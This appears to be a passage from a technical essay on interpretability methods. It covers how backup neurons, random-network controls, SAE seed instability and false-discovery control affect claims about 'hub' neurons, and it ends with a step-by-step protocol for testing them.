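Backup neurons can produce a false hub. Suppose 100 features all depend on a signal like the earlier min(1, x₁ + x₂), which either of two neurons can produce alone. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit keeps only one of the two neurons, and if it breaks ties by neuron number, it always keeps neuron 1. Neuron 1 then has a degree of 100 and neuron 2 a degree of zero, although the network uses them in the same way. RelP and direct contributions avoid this problem because they give every neuron a share of the credit instead of searching for a sufficient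 set.

The unstable circuits in the later study of EAP-IG could result from this kind of non-uniqueness. But Méloux and colleagues point out in that study that small samples and approximation errors could produce the same instability even if only one circuit were correct.

### Tracing a random network

Another way to find which results come from the method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. This idea became well known through work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively through the layers or in one layer at a time. If the map hardly changed, it could not reflect what the classifier had learned. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), lists guided backpropagation and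 Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed this test.

Later work made the test harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves gradients unmodified in the backward pass responded to randomisation. RelP modifies its gradients, so we should test it rather than assume it would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random network. A method can therefore fail the original test because the images leave little room for its maps to differ.

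Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to dictionaries. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
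- The same, but with the trained token vectors kept.
- The model as it was before training began.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting vector, as a control that should fail.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate that feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and random networks had similar scores. Only the noise control scored close to chance.

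A random network can do this well because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Text contains many rare words, and a feature that is active on one rare word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked for this by measuring the variety of tokens that activated each feature. In the trained models, the variety increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

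*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. SAEs with encoder or decoder vectors frozen at random values reconstructed activations only modestly worse than fully trained ones. SAEs whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from their random starting points did about as well as trained ReLU SAEs. Tracing a random encoder vector will still produce a list of neurons, and we may not be able to tell from the SAE's overall quality scores that the vector is random.

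To use a random network as a control for neuron reuse, we have to train a new dictionary on its activations, because the old one was fitted to the trained network's. Neuron 500 in the random network does not correspond to neuron 500 in the trained one, so we can compare only the overall distribution of degrees. If the random network has as many hubs, the number of hubs is not evidence of anything the model learned.

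We need a different control for a particular neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several that require no retraining. One is to apply a random rotation to the residual stream. For direct contributions, we can get the same effect by applying a single random rotation to all the encoder vectors. This preserves the neurons' activations, the lengths of their write vectors and the angles between features, but it destroys any alignment between neurons and features. A neuron that is still a hub after the rotation has a high degree because of the size of its output. Rotation also removes the encoder vectors' tendency to be nearly perpendicular to the average activation vector, so it is best to calculate contributions using each neuron's deviation from its average activation.

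### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a dictionary starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even with the same number of active features.

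Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so we can't treat either percentage as typical of SAEs.

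Removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely unstable features are active. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often than descriptions of stable features (38.9% compared with 11.3%).

Features with matching decoder vectors may still have different circuits, because the circuits depend on encoder vectors. The matching rule is also fairly loose. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of each vector's squared length comes from a component perpendicular to the other vector, and different neurons could write along that component.

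Although unstable features rarely reappeared individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Each SAE seems to divide that region in its own way. We can see what this does to a neuron's degree by taking two features in a plane:

| | Encoder vectors | Contributions of a neuron that writes (1, 0) | Degree with a cutoff of 0.5 |
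|---|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Second dictionary | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 and −0.71 | 2 |

The neuron's degree doubles, although neither the network nor the region has changed. The length of the neuron's output within the plane is 1 in both cases. For unstable features, it therefore makes sense to measure how much a neuron writes into the whole region rather than count individual features. We could instead trace only stable features, but these are active more often than unstable ones, so this would bias the sample, much as Kendiukhov's early choice of labelled features in Geneformer did.

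### Controlling false discoveries

When we test thousands of neurons, some will look like hubs by chance. If none of 10,000 neurons is a real hub and we test each separately at the usual 5% level, we would still expect about 500 false hubs. Twenty random controls would not fix this on their own, because the lowest p-value they can give is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A simple solution is to record the largest degree of any neuron in each of the 20 controls. If a neuron's degree in the real data exceeds all 20 maximums, the result already accounts for the number of neurons we searched. This test is strict and may miss moderate hubs in a layer where a few neurons have very large outputs. Comparing neurons only with others of similar output size would help.

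In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a less strict method called knockoffs to choose features related to the sentiment of film reviews. Each feature gets an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link to the reviews' labels. A classifier then receives both, and the method keeps features that are clearly more useful than their copies. It kept 129 of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, or about 13 of the 129.

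Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak. The guarantee also depends on how closely the copies resemble real features. Enkhbayar built them from a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly describes a feature that is zero on most tokens.

Even perfect control of false discoveries would show only that the features are associated with the labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that associations in ordinary data generally do not determine what happens when we intervene. An intervention can push activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, so the data contain no information about the result. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest association barely changed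 the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of a feature ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while associations did so in only 17% to 35%. Associations did worse than guessing, probably in part because the association method uses only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. These results are a reason to study neuron circuits with attribution and ablation rather than with correlations between neurons and features.

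### Features learned from recordings of living neurons

Researchers also train dictionaries on models of brain activity, where "neuron" means a living cell. POYO+ is a transformer, trained on data from 256 mice, that predicts what a mouse is seeing or doing from recordings of cells in its visual cortex. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) added an SAE with 192 features near the end of this model and studied recordings of mice watching moving stripes. Adding the SAE lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the stripes' direction from about 45% to a little over 40%; guessing would give 12.5%. Some features responded to particular directions or to genetic types of cell, and zeroing the features associated with a property made the model worse at predicting it.

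These ablations changed the fitted model, not a brain. We could also trace a feature back to the recorded cells by treating each cell's recording as an input. The attribution score would measure how much POYO+ relied on that recording, rather than what the cell does for the mouse.

Suppose cell A's recording contributes 1.0 to a feature score and cell B's contributes 2.0, and that in the living brain, A is responsible for half of B's activity. If we delete A's recording and rerun the model, the score falls by 1.0, because B's recording stays the same. If we could repeat the same moment in the brain with A silenced, B's activity would halve and the score would fall by 2.0. But an experimenter can only silence A in a new trial, when the animal's state will have changed. Guo and colleagues could calculate gradients, but an experimenter can't run a backward pass through a brain.

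Unrecorded cells are another problem. They cannot receive credit, so the model may attribute their influence to recorded cells with similar activity. A recorded cell could then look like a hub because it stands in for many unrecorded ones. Each cell also belongs to only one mouse, so we can't count its reuse across animals and can at most compare cell types.

### A protocol for testing hubs

In an artificial network, we can test whether a hub comes from the network or the method by repeating the analysis and changing one choice at a time. Before starting, we should fix the definition of a hub and choose a random sample of features, including ones without a clear label.

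| Step | What we change | What it shows if the neuron fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Second rule | Use integrated gradients instead of RelP | Its degree depends on effects that one rule freezes or divides differently, such as changes in attention |
| 2. Second baseline | Use average activations instead of zero | It mostly contributes a constant amount |
| 3. Second cutoff | Halve the cutoff, then double it | Many of its contributions are close to the cutoff |
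| 4. Second dictionary | Train with a new seed | Its degree depends on how the dictionary divides the activation space |
| 5. New passages | Draw a fresh random sample for each feature | A few unusual passages produced its degree |
| 6. Randomised controls | Rotate the encoder vectors, and trace a random network | It is still a hub after the rotation, so the size of its output is enough to explain its degree |
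| 7. Ablation | Remove it and measure the feature scores | Other neurons compensate for it, or the attribution scores are wrong |

The hubs' degrees will tend to fall in any repeat, because we picked the hubs for their high degrees in the first run, and chance probably raised some of those degrees. Step 5 measures this effect because it changes only the passages. If 27 of 30 hubs remain hubs on new passages but only 14 do under a second rule, most of the loss under the second rule is due to the rule.

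In step 4, we group near-copies of features within each dictionary and compare every neuron's degree in the two, because we can't look up the same features in the new dictionary. We should also trace features just below the activation cutoff, since Karl Li found in experiments with different seeds that leaving them out makes circuits look more different than they are.

The random network in step 6 tests only the overall number of hubs, so a bad result there does not rule out individual hubs that pass the other steps.

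Step 7 uses the earlier ablation tests, including the comparison with neurons that have similarly large outputs. If the ablations hardly change the feature scores even when we hold later MLP outputs fixed, the attribution scores were probably wrong.

The report should list every hub from the first run with its degree in each repeat, including the hubs that failed. A neuron that fails only step 1 may still be important to the network, for example because it affects which positions attention heads attend to, but we should describe it as a hub under one attribution rule. We should call a neuron a hub without naming the method only if it passes all the individual tests.
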